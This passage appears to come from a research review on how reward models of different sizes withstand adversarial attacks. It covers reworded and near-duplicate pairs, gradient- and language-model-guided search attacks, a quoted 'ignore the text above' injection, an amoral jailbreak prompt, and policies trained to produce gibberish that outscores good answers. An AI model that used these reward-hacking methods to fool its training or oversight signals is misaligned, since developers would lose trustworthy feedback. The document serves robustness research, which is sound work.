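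Three model sizes, with none between 7 and 72 billion parameters, are too few to show whether the ability appears suddenly or builds up gradually. The available results look fairly gradual, since the smallest model improves on no test set, the middle one on some, and the largest on all.

The choice of loss as the measure can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Imagine a reward model that ranks a share a of the pairs correctly and separates every pair by the same gap g. Its mean loss is

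L = a · log(1 + e^(−g)) + (1 − a) · log(1 + e^g)

As training continues, a model often becomes more confident, which means that g grows. Whether the loss then rises or falls depends on the accuracy:

| Accuracy | Loss at a gap of 0.2 | Loss at a gap of 1.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.69 | 0.76 | Rises |
| 65% | 0.67 | 0.66 | Nearly flat |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.56 | Falls |

A wider gap g lowers a model's loss only while its accuracy a is greater than σ(g), the probability the model assigns to its own choice. As the gap widens, three models with evenly spaced accuracies can therefore have losses that move in different directions, even though none of them has learned anything new about which answer is right.

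This explanation of the WorldPM curves is only a possibility, but the fine-tuning results give it some support. The 7-billion-parameter model's loss on RM-Bench code rose during WorldPM training, yet starting from WorldPM raised its accuracy on the same pairs by 1.8, 5.0 and 6.4 points with the three fine-tuning sets. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 8.1, 2.9 and 0.9 points. The smaller model evidently learned something useful about code from the forum comparisons that didn't show in its loss curve. I read the six curves as evidence that larger reward models learn from forum votes on a wider range of problems, which is a weaker claim than emergence.

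### Similar instructions with different answers

A correct answer can become wrong when it is attached to a slightly different question. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, used this to build a test called Contrast Instructions. In one pair, the first question asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Given one question, the reward model has to score the answer to that question above the answer to the other. A program picked pairs of instructions that were similar in meaning but not equivalent from four datasets, covering forum questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases.

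The reward models, based on the 7-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA, ranked 75.6% of ordinary test pairs correctly but only 53.6% of near-duplicate pairs that differ in correctness. Human annotators got 82.8%, though they were the researchers themselves and judged a sample of 100 items.

Shen and colleagues also held the answer fixed and compared its scores under the two questions. The reward models got 49.4% and the humans 81.7%. This result is less damning than it looks, because training doesn't determine how scores for different questions compare. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one question would leave the loss unchanged.

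Contrast Instructions has results for only one model size, so it can't show an effect of size. It shows that the training data were part of the problem. After Shen and colleagues added training examples in the same format, accuracy with the question held fixed rose from 53.6% to 64.2%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs rose by only a point. Human raters also scored answers from a chatbot trained with such a reward model higher for usefulness (57.8%, compared with 50.9% for the standard reward model), but found almost no difference in factual accuracy.

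Newer reward models of similar size do much better on a related task. In LLMBar's largest adversarial group, the rejected response also answers a similar but different instruction. On 134 of these pairs, Liu, Bo and colleagues measured accuracies of 79% and 86% for two reward models with 3 billion parameters and 90% for one with 8 billion. A 20-billion-parameter model got 65%. The tests aren't identical, but it seems unlikely that LLaMA failed in 2023 because 7 billion parameters were too few.

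### Legal answers with one flaw

RewardHackBench, the benchmark in *HARVE*, has 1,203 pairs, of which 419 come from LLMBar. The other 784 are legal pairs, for which GPT-5-mini rewrote lawyers' correct answers ("gold" responses) into "hacked" ones, each with a single type of flaw. Hacked responses have on average 1% more words than gold ones. Law students reviewed the pairs and fixed or rejected those with an incorrect gold response, an unintended second error or an obvious giveaway.

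Some of the eight types of legal flaw are small edits, such as leaving out one element of a legal test. Others, such as replacing the answer with disclaimers, change more of the text, so not every pair is strictly a near-duplicate.

Liu, Bo and colleagues tested eight scalar reward models on 967 of the pairs and reported averages from 67.5% to 84.1%. The table separates the legal pairs from the LLMBar pairs, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

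| Reward model | Parameters | Legal pairs | LLMBar pairs | Hedge stripping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6B | 71.0% | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 74.3% |
| GRM (Llama-3.2) | 3B | 66.1% | 85.0% | 21.4% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama-3.2) | 3B | 82.5% | 83.3% | 75.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 80.7% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| FsfairX (Llama-3) | 8B | 77.9% | 63.7% | 40.0% |
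| Skywork (Llama-3.1) | 8B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 62.9% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 77.1% |

Hedge stripping means deleting words such as "likely", "generally" or "in most cases", so that an uncertain legal conclusion reads as certain. Two reward models do worse than chance on these pairs. GRM scores the overconfident version higher in 55 of 70 cases, whereas the smallest model in the table scores the careful version higher in 50 of 70. A model that scores far below 50% is responding to the missing hedges consistently but in the wrong direction, perhaps because its training comparisons favoured confident answers.

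In the paper's table, the 20-billion-parameter model beats each of the two Llama-based Skywork models on six types of flaw, trails on five and ties on two. This contradicts the paper's statement that it trails them on most types. On the legal pairs it has the highest score of all eight models, though only by one pair out of 548. Its lower overall average comes from the LLMBar pairs, particularly those with off-topic answers.

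### Comparisons across and within families

Comparisons across families help someone choosing between released models, but they don't isolate the effect of size. GRM and the smaller Llama-based Skywork model have the same size and base model, yet their scores differ by 16 points on the legal pairs and 54 on hedge stripping.

The two InternLM2 models allow a better comparison, assuming that their developers trained both on similar data. Going from 1.8 to 20 billion parameters adds 9 points on the legal pairs and 11 on the LLMBar pairs, but the effect varies a great deal by type of flaw:

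| Type of legal flaw | 1.8B | 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning bent towards what the user wants | 51.4% | 91.4% |
| Missing element of a legal test | 45.7% | 61.4% |
| Disclaimers in place of an answer | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Reversed burden of proof | 87.1% | 100% |
| Invented cases | 93.5% | 98.4% |
| Removed hedges | 74.3% | 77.1% |
| Added legal jargon | 81.2% | 75.4% |
| Irrelevant extra citations | 95.5% | 79.1% |

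The larger model improves most on pairs where the flaw is in the reasoning and gets worse on pairs where the flaw is in the presentation. The decline may occur because a larger model recognises more of the added citations as real and scores the answer higher for them, but nobody has tested this. Each row covers only 62 to 70 pairs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The same two models also differ on RM-Bench's hard portion, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Accuracy on code rises from 25.1% to 35.8%, still well below chance, while accuracy on mathematics falls from 69.7% to 67.9%. None of the eight reward models scores above 52% on hard code. A small error in a program is hard to detect even when the styles match, and a more attractive style outweighs it.

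Together, the InternLM2 results, the Qwen2.5 results and the 8-point gain of the Skywork series on Qwen3 bases suggest that larger models usually do better within a family, but that differences in training data can easily outweigh the effect of size.

### What the hidden state already contains

A reward model can misrank a near-duplicate pair because its hidden state doesn't encode the error, or because its final layer gives the error too little weight. *HARVE* edits the final layer's weights, which helps distinguish these two causes.

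For each type of flaw on which a reward model did badly, Liu, Bo and colleagues took about 20 training pairs and kept those that the model misranked, usually around half. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of the hacked and gold responses, which gives a direction associated with being fooled. They then reduced the part of w that lies along these directions:

w(new) = w − α · P · w

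Here P projects w onto the span of the directions. At α = 1 the edit removes that component of w completely, and larger values reverse its direction. α was chosen separately for each model, between 1.1 and 2.5.

After the edit, the 0.6-billion-parameter model ranks 85.6% of the legal test pairs correctly, up from 71.0% and above all eight unedited models, including the one with 20 billion parameters. The comparison favours the edited model because it was given examples of the same types of flaw. Even so, the result suggests that the smallest model was not limited by its size on most of these pairs.

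The results differ on code. On RM-Bench's hard code pairs, the same edit lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 44.2% to 37.1%. It raises the accuracy of five other models, in one case from 25% to 49%, but none of the eight exceeds 51% after the edit. This would be expected if the edit weakened a preference for attractive style without helping the models detect bugs. The directions came from legal answers, so a different edit might do better on code. But the models' hidden states may not contain a reliable sign of the bug, in which case changing the final layer could not supply one.

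## Small edits and rewordings

A reward model should lower its score when a one-character change introduces a bug, but not when it introduces a typo. Some tests use near-duplicate pairs to check whether the model detects small differences that matter. Others edit the text without changing which answer is better and check whether the ranking stays the same. The milder version of these tests applies the same edits to every pair, while the harsher version uses a program to search for the edits that raise a bad answer's score the most.

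### Edits that should change nothing

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited the labelled pairs of RewardBench in 28 ways. In one pair, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen answer is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected one lists sharks, whales and dolphins, one more than requested. After simulated typing errors, the chosen answer reads "Dolphin anw shark." and the rejected one contains "syarks" and "pcean". Both answers are slightly worse, so a reward model could reasonably lower both scores, but the chosen answer is still better. Wu and colleagues therefore mainly measured changes in ranking accuracy.

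Nine of the edits follow fixed templates. For example, one puts quotation marks around the text, another adds a random Twitter handle, and a third copies the chosen answer into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. Another template encodes the prompt in Rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. Ten edits imitate noise from ordinary use, such as typing errors, a language model's paraphrase, or a translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety questions.

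Wu and colleagues tested the edits on ten models from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were scalar reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three were generative reward models with 8 or 70 billion. The edits using quotation marks and Twitter handles lowered no model's accuracy by more than 2 points. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 14 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 15 for the 27-billion-parameter model, and 10 for a 70-billion-parameter model. In one case, the 27-billion-parameter model, a Skywork reward model built on Gemma 2, reversed its preference after a rewording that changed a few words but kept the meaning.

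Replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e", lowered scores even more. Models with 8 to 70 billion parameters scored 51–63%, not far above guessing. The two letters look the same to a human reader, but the computer stores them as different characters, so the model receives an unfamiliar sequence of tokens.

Some of the errors come from relying on an answer's format, which raises a model's score on RewardBench. In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the right answer always has its final result in a box and the wrong answer always has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 95% to 73%, so it had evidently been relying on the box to some extent.

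The accuracy figures probably understate how unstable the rankings are. If, out of 100 rankings, an edit makes ten correct ones wrong and eight wrong ones correct, accuracy drops by only 2 points even though 18 rankings have changed. A few of the changes may be justified, though, because a paraphrase can lose a detail that made the chosen answer better or repair a clumsy rejected one. Wu and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand only on a small scale.

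### Larger and smaller models on the same edits

Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy drops by similar amounts in smaller and larger models. Their ten models include a smaller and a larger one from each of three series, so the detailed results allow a comparison by size within each series. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in points, for some of the more damaging edits.

| Edit | GRM, 3B → 8B | Skywork-Reward, 8B → 27B | Skywork-Critic (generative), 8B → 70B |
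|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letter in 30% of words | 7 → 10 | 5 → 19 | 5 → 3 |
| Prompt encoded in Rot-13 | 26 → 64 | 25 → 19 | 14 → 9 |
| Chosen answer copied before the prompt, "ignore the text above" | 28 → 34 | 9 → 15 | 13 → 14 |
| Chosen answer copied after the prompt, "ignore the text below" | 9 → 19 | 8 → 15 | 6 → 11 |
| Variable names shortened and spaces removed in code | 8 → 7 | 2 → 18 | 9 → 2 |
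| "# bad" after each line of correct code, "# good" after each line of wrong code | 86 → 63 | 71 → 41 | 76 → 57 |
| Other answer's code appended where it never runs | 49 → 46 | 78 → 31 | 35 → 49 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 13 → 6 | 23 → 19 | 15 → 15 |
| Prompt that asks for an amoral character who never refuses | 2 → 50 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 3 |

In each series, the larger model loses less accuracy than the smaller one on only four of the nine edits. The Skywork-Critic pair gives the fairest comparison because both models are built on Llama 3.1, whereas the GRM models are built on different versions of Llama 3, and the two Skywork-Reward models on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In the Skywork-Critic pair, the larger model loses somewhat less accuracy from typing errors and much less from shortened code, but more when the prompt contains text that it should ignore.

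The 27-billion-parameter model's results need particular caution. It ranked only 79% of the unedited pairs correctly, compared with 92% for the smallest GRM model. That is surprisingly low for a model that Wu and colleagues chose for its high leaderboard rank. Something about how it ran in these tests may have lowered its accuracy, and could also have affected how much its accuracy dropped on the edited pairs.

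The misleading comments in code are the only edit where larger size clearly goes with greater robustness across all ten models. After the edit, the six models with up to 8 billion parameters rank 10–32% of the pairs correctly, and the four with at least 20 billion rank 39–63% correctly. To resist this edit, a model has to judge the code correctly despite the comment next to it, which larger models can plausibly do better. Still, two of the four larger models follow the comments more often than the code.

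There is no such benefit with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. In the jailbreak pairs, the chosen answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies. When one jailbreak is wrapped around the request, the accuracy of Self-taught Evaluator, a generative reward model with 70 billion parameters, drops from 91% to 8%, while the 3-billion-parameter GRM model stays at 90%. The large model may be treating the jailbreak as a legitimate instruction and penalizing the refusal for disobeying it. Both Skywork-Critic models, which are also generative, still get at least 89% with the same jailbreak, so the drop isn't inevitable for this type of model.

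Robustness to one kind of edit is also a poor predictor of robustness to another. On the hedge-stripping pairs of Liu, Bo and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model scored 77% and the small GRM model scored 21%. The order reverses with the jailbreak that defeats Self-taught Evaluator, where InternLM2 scored 32% and GRM scored 90%.

Changes to training can reduce the drops without a larger model. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings with an extra penalty for scoring a response y and its paraphrase y′ differently:

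Loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here x is the prompt, s is the human rating, and α sets the strength of the penalty. On the Chat Hard part of RewardBench, the penalty cut the average loss of accuracy from 16.6 to 8.7 points, even though the model had trained only on paraphrases and most of the edits were of other kinds. About half of that improvement comes from a fall in accuracy on the unedited pairs, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the edited pairs rose only from 54.1% to 57.7%.

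### Early search attacks

The edits in *reWordBench* are the same for every reward model. Wu and colleagues expected edits fitted to a particular model to do more damage. Shen and colleagues had already tried such attacks in 2023, using six procedures, some published and some their own. Two alter letters and four replace words. The simplest edits both responses, keeping a replacement if it lowers the chosen response's score or raises the rejected response's score, and stops once the rejected response scores higher.

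Shen and colleagues attacked reward models built on GPT-2 (0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and LLaMA (7 billion). Every model became less accurate as the edits accumulated, whether the text was a forum answer, translation, summary or paraphrase. Robustness increased with each step up in model size. Shen and colleagues suggest that larger models capture more of the diversity of human language, so unusual wording affects them less.

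This is some evidence that size helps, but it is weak. The larger models were also released later (GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-J in 2021 and LLaMA in 2023), and later models had more and better pretraining. GPT-J and LLaMA are almost the same size, so the difference between them is more likely due to pretraining. Only the two GPT-2 models differ mainly in size, and the smaller one is tiny by current standards.

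The measure also favours models that were more accurate to begin with. Shen and colleagues plotted accuracy after each round of edits, so a model that started with more correct rankings could lose more of them than another model and still score higher. The order of the four models could partly reflect their accuracy before the edits.

### Attacks on one series at three sizes

Tamber and colleagues avoided unequal starting points by attacking only pairs that every model ranked correctly. They used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a deliberately difficult successor to RewardBench, with three rejected responses each, for a total of 300 attempts per kind of search attack. The chosen response stayed fixed while the program edited the rejected one for up to 512 steps, using one of three methods to propose edits.

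The crudest method makes random changes. It inserts, deletes or swaps letters, and duplicates, deletes or swaps words.

The second method, HotFlip, uses the reward model's gradients, so it requires access to the weights. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at some position, replacing the old token with a new one changes the score by approximately

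Δr ≈ (e(new) − e(old)) · g

The program can therefore estimate the effects of many swaps at once and score only the most promising ones. These estimates are approximate because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while swapping a token is a large change.

The third method hides a word and uses a separate language model, ModernBERT, to suggest words that fit the gap. This produces much more readable text and needs only the reward model's scores.

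Tamber and colleagues ran these attacks on three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, all trained on the same 26 million pairs. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the mean number of steps, counting a failed attack as 512 steps.

| Attack | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and word edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
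| Language-model-guided swaps | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model is the most robust to all three search attacks, and the 1-billion and 8-billion models are nearly equal. With letter and word edits, the attacks succeeded 258 times on the 1-billion model, 172 times on the 3-billion model and 252 times on the 8-billion model. The difference between the smallest and largest models could easily be due to chance, but the 3-billion model's count is too low for chance to explain. Successful attacks also took longer on the 3-billion model, averaging about 224 steps, compared with 147 and 158 on the other two.

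Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness does not necessarily scale with a model's size or effectiveness. Their caution is warranted because the pattern depends heavily on a single model. Tests of only the two smaller models would have shown a large benefit from size, while tests of only the two larger ones would have shown a large harm.

The two smaller models give the cleaner comparison because both are built on Llama 3.2, whereas the largest is built on Llama 3.1. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters lowers the success rates of the three search attacks by 29, 18 and 5 points. The reversal at 8 billion may be due to the different base model, the size, or chance in the training run.

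Testing a single model at each size can't separate these causes. Three variants of Tamber and colleagues' own 3-billion-parameter reward model, trained with different weights on a paraphrase penalty, give a rough idea of how much chance matters. Letter and word edits succeed against them 86% to 93% of the time. Small changes in training can evidently shift the result by several points, but a gap of 27 points, like the one between the two larger Skywork models, would be unusual. Training several models at each size, from one generation of base models, would settle the question.

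### Why a more accurate model can be easier to attack

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model is much better at ranking ordinary pairs than the 3-billion one, so its weakness under attack may seem odd. However, the number of steps an attack needs depends on two quantities:

Steps needed ≈ (r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / average gain per step

A larger reward model's better judgment of ordinary answers may widen the score gap that an attack has to close. But the model can also react more strongly to odd changes in the text, which increases the attack's gain per step. If one reward model separates two answers by 4 points and the search gains 0.02 points per step, the attack takes 200 steps. If another model separates them by 8 points but the search gains 0.05 points per step, the attack takes only 160. Tamber and colleagues don't report the gaps or the gains, so it is unclear which effect explains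 the 8-billion-parameter model's results.

The Bradley-Terry loss acts only on the responses in the training pairs, so more capacity or more ordinary data could reliably improve the numerator, while the denominator might improve or get worse.

### What counts as a successful attack

The insertion test has a much looser criterion than the others. Tamber and colleagues insert an unrelated sentence into the chosen response, and the attack succeeds if the score rises at all. An increase of 0.01 counts, even if it would never lift a bad answer above a good one.

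The largest model wrongly gives a response with an irrelevant sentence a higher score than the original in 2.01% of cases, about four times the smallest model's rate of 0.46%. The error becomes more common with size, but all three models score correctly in about 98% of cases or more. Tamber and colleagues tried at least 100 sentences on each response, so the percentages are precise for these responses. However, the responses come from only 100 prompts, and a handful of responses that score higher with almost any insertion could produce the whole difference.

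In about half of the insertions, a language model blended the irrelevant sentence into the response and could reword the text around it. The rest simply added the sentence at the start, middle or end. Some of the blended versions may read better than the originals for reasons unrelated to the added sentence.

The search attacks have a stricter criterion, since a rejected response must outscore the chosen one. But the edits can also make the rejected response less bad. In one example, a user asks for instructions for building a generator of racial slurs. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected response complies in eight steps. The program may edit only the later steps, and after 195 swaps guided by ModernBERT, the rejected response outscores the refusal. By then, its ending warns that sharing such content is dangerous and that generating racist content is illegal.

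The first five steps are still there, so the refusal is clearly better and the reward model is wrong. But the search has partly moved the text towards what a reward model should prefer. This may help explain why the language-model-guided swaps succeed more often than the gradient-guided ones at every size, and in fewer steps, although they use less information about the reward model. Plausible words can add content that deserves a higher score, which random letters rarely do. Tamber and colleagues ran a related test with single edits and note that many such swaps may be valid in context.

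The letter and word edits are the clearest evidence of a fault because they produce text like "Step6,Test geniror", which no reader would consider an improvement. The three Skywork models also differ most on this attack.

### More data at the same size

Tamber and colleagues also trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model on the same Llama 3.2 base as the Skywork model of that size. They used HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, and an older Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs, far fewer than the 26 million behind Skywork-Reward-V2. They state that every model faced the same 100 prompts, without saying outright that this includes the Skywork series. If it does, the two 3-billion-parameter models show what different training data can do at a fixed size:

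| Attack | Own model, smaller dataset | Skywork-Reward-V2, 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Letter and word edits | 93.3% (98) | 57.3% (347) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% (94) | 68.3% (308) |
| Language-model-guided swaps | 99.3% (49) | 89.7% (180) |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.56% |

The Skywork model is more robust on every attack, and the search takes more than three times as many steps against it. Even the 1-billion-parameter Skywork model resists the search attacks better than Tamber and colleagues' model, which has three times as many parameters. Better training data, or more of it, seems to help even against scrambled text absent from the training pairs.

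We can't tell from this comparison whether the benefit came from the number of pairs or their quality, because the Skywork developers also curated their data heavily. The benefit also may not hold at other model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was trained on the same 26 million pairs, but letter and word edits still defeated it 84% of the time.

Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the same smaller dataset as their 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model was more accurate on ordinary RewardBench 2 pairs (70.3% compared with 65.3%), but they used it only to train policies and ran the search attacks only on the smaller model. Attacking both would have given clearer evidence about the effect of size.

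### How the search budget changes the result

Any success rate above depends on how long the search was allowed to run. Take the simplest possible attack, which tries random candidates without learning anything from their scores. If a share p of all candidates would fool the reward model, the chance that at least one of N candidates does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try independently has a 1% chance of fooling a reward model, 100 tries have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For a better model with a 0.1% chance per try, that falls to about 10%, but 1,000 tries bring it back to 63%, and with 10,000 tries both models are fooled almost every time. A test with few tries can therefore make the better model look safe, while one with very many can hide the tenfold difference in how often a single try succeeds.

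A search guided by the scores does much better than random guessing. Suppose an edit has a one in ten chance of raising the score, and the attack needs 100 such improvements. If a program makes 100 edits without checking the score, there is practically no chance that all of them will raise it. A program that scores 256 candidates at each step will almost always find an improvement to keep and build on, so it needs about 100 steps.

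Tamber and colleagues measured how the budget affects retrievers, models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. They compared an ordinary retriever with one trained on examples of letter and word edits.

| Search | Candidates per attack | Ordinary retriever | Trained against the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 candidates per step, 128 steps | about 8,000 | 72% | 9% |
| 256 candidates per step, 512 steps | about 131,000 | 99.7% | 78% |

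The defended retriever seems almost immune to the smaller search, where 9.28% of attacks succeed. With 16 times as many candidates, 78% succeed. This is close to the random-search formula's prediction of 1 − (1 − 0.0928)^16, or 79%. The close match must be partly luck, since the search builds on its earlier edits and some texts are easier to attack than others. Still, it suggests that the formula is a usable rule of thumb here.

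The same rule can convert the Skywork results into differences in how many candidates an attack needs. Letter and word edits succeed 86% of the time on the 1-billion-parameter model, and an attack on the 3-billion-parameter model would need about 2.3 times as many candidates to match that rate. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model is also more robust than Tamber and colleagues' own model of the same size, by a factor of about 3.2 in candidates. Between the Skywork models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, the factor is only 1.07.

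These are small factors for an attacker. The slowest of the three searches, which used gradient-guided swaps, took roughly a day on a single GPU for all the attacks on one 3-billion-parameter reward model, so doubling or tripling the budget would add a day or two.

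## Text optimised to score highly

A search attack edits one response at a time and starts from scratch with the next. An attacker can instead train a language model to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly, using the same reinforcement learning that developers use to train chatbots. This takes more computing at the start, but once the attacking model has learned a weakness, it can exploit that weakness on new prompts without further search.

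### Answers that divide two reward models

An attacker can't tell from a high score alone whether an answer has fooled the reward model or is good. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model to tell these cases apart. Its method, Adv-RM, rewards the attacking policy when the target reward model scores an answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt and the second reward model scores it very low. The attacker needs both models' scores but not their weights. The team, from Nvidia and Georgia Tech, needed around 12 hours on 16 GPUs to train an attacking policy, about eight times the GPU time of the slowest search attack by Tamber and colleagues.

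Disagreement between reward models is little guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter one and treated the large model's score as the true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the attacking policy's answers, where larger disagreements usually went with lower quality.

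The two smaller models had the same base and training pairs, and differed only in the random order of the data. The attack still found answers that one of these models scored above average but the 70-billion-parameter model scored far below nearly all ordinary answers. It succeeded on 93% of the prompts used to train the attacking policy and on all of the test prompts. Replacing words with synonyms never succeeded by the same standard. A reward model's scores for strange answers evidently depend partly on chance differences in training.

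### Targets with 27 to 340 billion parameters

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three released reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the attacking policy's answer above an ordinary answer but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged about 50 pairs for each target without knowing which method had produced them. Two large language models also judged pairs from 128 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders.

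| Target | Parameters | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 3 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2) | 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Human judges found the two larger targets harder to attack than the smallest. That gap is too large to be chance, but the gap between the 70- and 340-billion-parameter models is only about two pairs in fifty. The language-model judges found the 340-billion-parameter model easier to attack than the 70-billion one, by a wide margin when the judge was Llama 3 405B. That judge belongs to the same model family as the 70-billion-parameter target and may share some of its weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial answers can fool language-model judges too, which would make the attack look less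 successful than it was.

The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model also used a different second reward model. The 70-billion-parameter model had filled that role in the attacks on the other two targets, so the team replaced it with an in-house model. The choice matters because changing the weight of the second model's score cut the success rate from 93% to 16% in the 8-billion-parameter tests.

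This leaves the 27- and 340-billion-parameter models. The attacks on both used the same second reward model and a policy built from the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The larger model was harder to attack by 17 to 23 points, depending on which of the three judges was used. At least two things besides size could explain this gap. Nvidia made both the 340-billion-parameter target and the second reward model, so they may agree more often, which would leave the attack fewer answers to find. Also, a Skywork model with the same size and base as the 27-billion-parameter target did unusually badly in *reWordBench*, even on unedited pairs, so the target's weakness may not be typical of reward models of that size.

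The attack also found a different fault in each target. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion one to answers without punctuation. An answer without punctuation can still be useful, so judges may have called more of those pairs a tie, which counts as a failed attack. If so, the success rate understates how much better the largest model did, since its fault was milder. But the attack was not rewarded for finding other faults once it had found one that raised the score, so each model may have faults it missed.

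Answers that fooled one reward model rarely fooled another. Bukharin and colleagues report weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the attack on the 340-billion-parameter model selected answers that the 70-billion-parameter model scored low, and such answers could hardly fool both. Still, an attacker apparently needs scores from the actual target or a very similar model.

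The comparison is weak evidence that larger reward models resist this attack better, but strong evidence that they are still vulnerable to it. An attacking policy with about a fortieth as many parameters as the largest target model fooled it in roughly four out of five cases.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A plainly gibberish answer can be judged bad without a second reward model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained attacking policies whose output reached the target reward model as meaningless text. The policies received only the target's scores. The two targets were the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. GPT-5 wrote one comparison answer for each of 100 test prompts, and the attack made eight attempts per prompt.

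The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of attempts that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based target | Qwen-based target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1%) |
| Attack, first version | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| Attack, second version | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

On the Llama-based target, the second version scored 26 points higher than GPT-5 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies about a four-in-a-trillion chance that a rater would prefer GPT-5's answer.

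The reward models give low scores to most gibberish, including random tokens, so the attack doesn't succeed simply because they reward anything unfamiliar. Before training, output from the second version of the attack averaged −18 against the Llama-based target, worse than random tokens, and beat GPT-5 in about 1% of attempts. Training then found the rare gibberish that scores well.

Most of its high score comes from the end of the text. Zhang and colleagues cut the first version's responses short and scored what was left. The first seven-eighths of the text scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's score, and the last eighth raised the average above 30. The attacking policy had trained on scores for whole responses, so it wasn't rewarded for writing beginnings that scored well on their own.

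The Llama-based target ranked first on RewardBench 2 and scored higher than the Qwen-based one on RM-Bench, but it was no more resistant to the attacks and, if anything, overrated the gibberish by more. Raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable, but the distance between each model's scores for GPT-5 answers and random tokens gives a rough common unit. In that unit, the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 0.8 and 1.3 on the Llama-based model, and by 0.5 and 0.4 on the Qwen-based one. The attacking policies also differed, so the two targets may not have faced equally strong attacks.

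These results don't show how size affects robustness, because both targets have 8 billion parameters. The Skywork series has smaller versions trained on the same 26 million pairs, so the effect of size would be fairly easy to test. Tamber and colleagues compared three sizes of the Llama-based series and found the 8-billion-parameter model about as easy to fool as the 1-billion-parameter one, but their attacks edited existing responses and may depend on other weaknesses.

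An ordinary policy is also unlikely to write this kind of gibberish, because it starts out producing fluent text and developers usually penalise it for drifting far from its starting point. The result shows that nonsense with very high scores exists and can be found using only the scores.

### Reward models that score each step

A process reward model scores every step of a worked solution instead of only the final answer. Developers use them mainly for mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two Skywork process reward models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and one from the Qwen2.5-Math series (7 billion).

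Their attack needs more access than the previous two because it uses the target's gradients, which require its weights. It searches for a block of text that raises the score of flawed solutions when added to them. Tiwari and colleagues optimised one block for eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, then tested the same block on eight solutions from the 2025 contest. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the averages for the longest blocks.

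| Process reward model | 2024 problems, before → after | New 2025 problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The attack on the smallest model carried over almost fully to new problems. On the larger Skywork model, a small gain carried over. On the Qwen model, the added text lowered scores even on the problems used to optimise it. The paper's introduction says that the attack pushes scores above 0.9 on flawed reasoning, but doesn't mention that this happened only with the smallest model.

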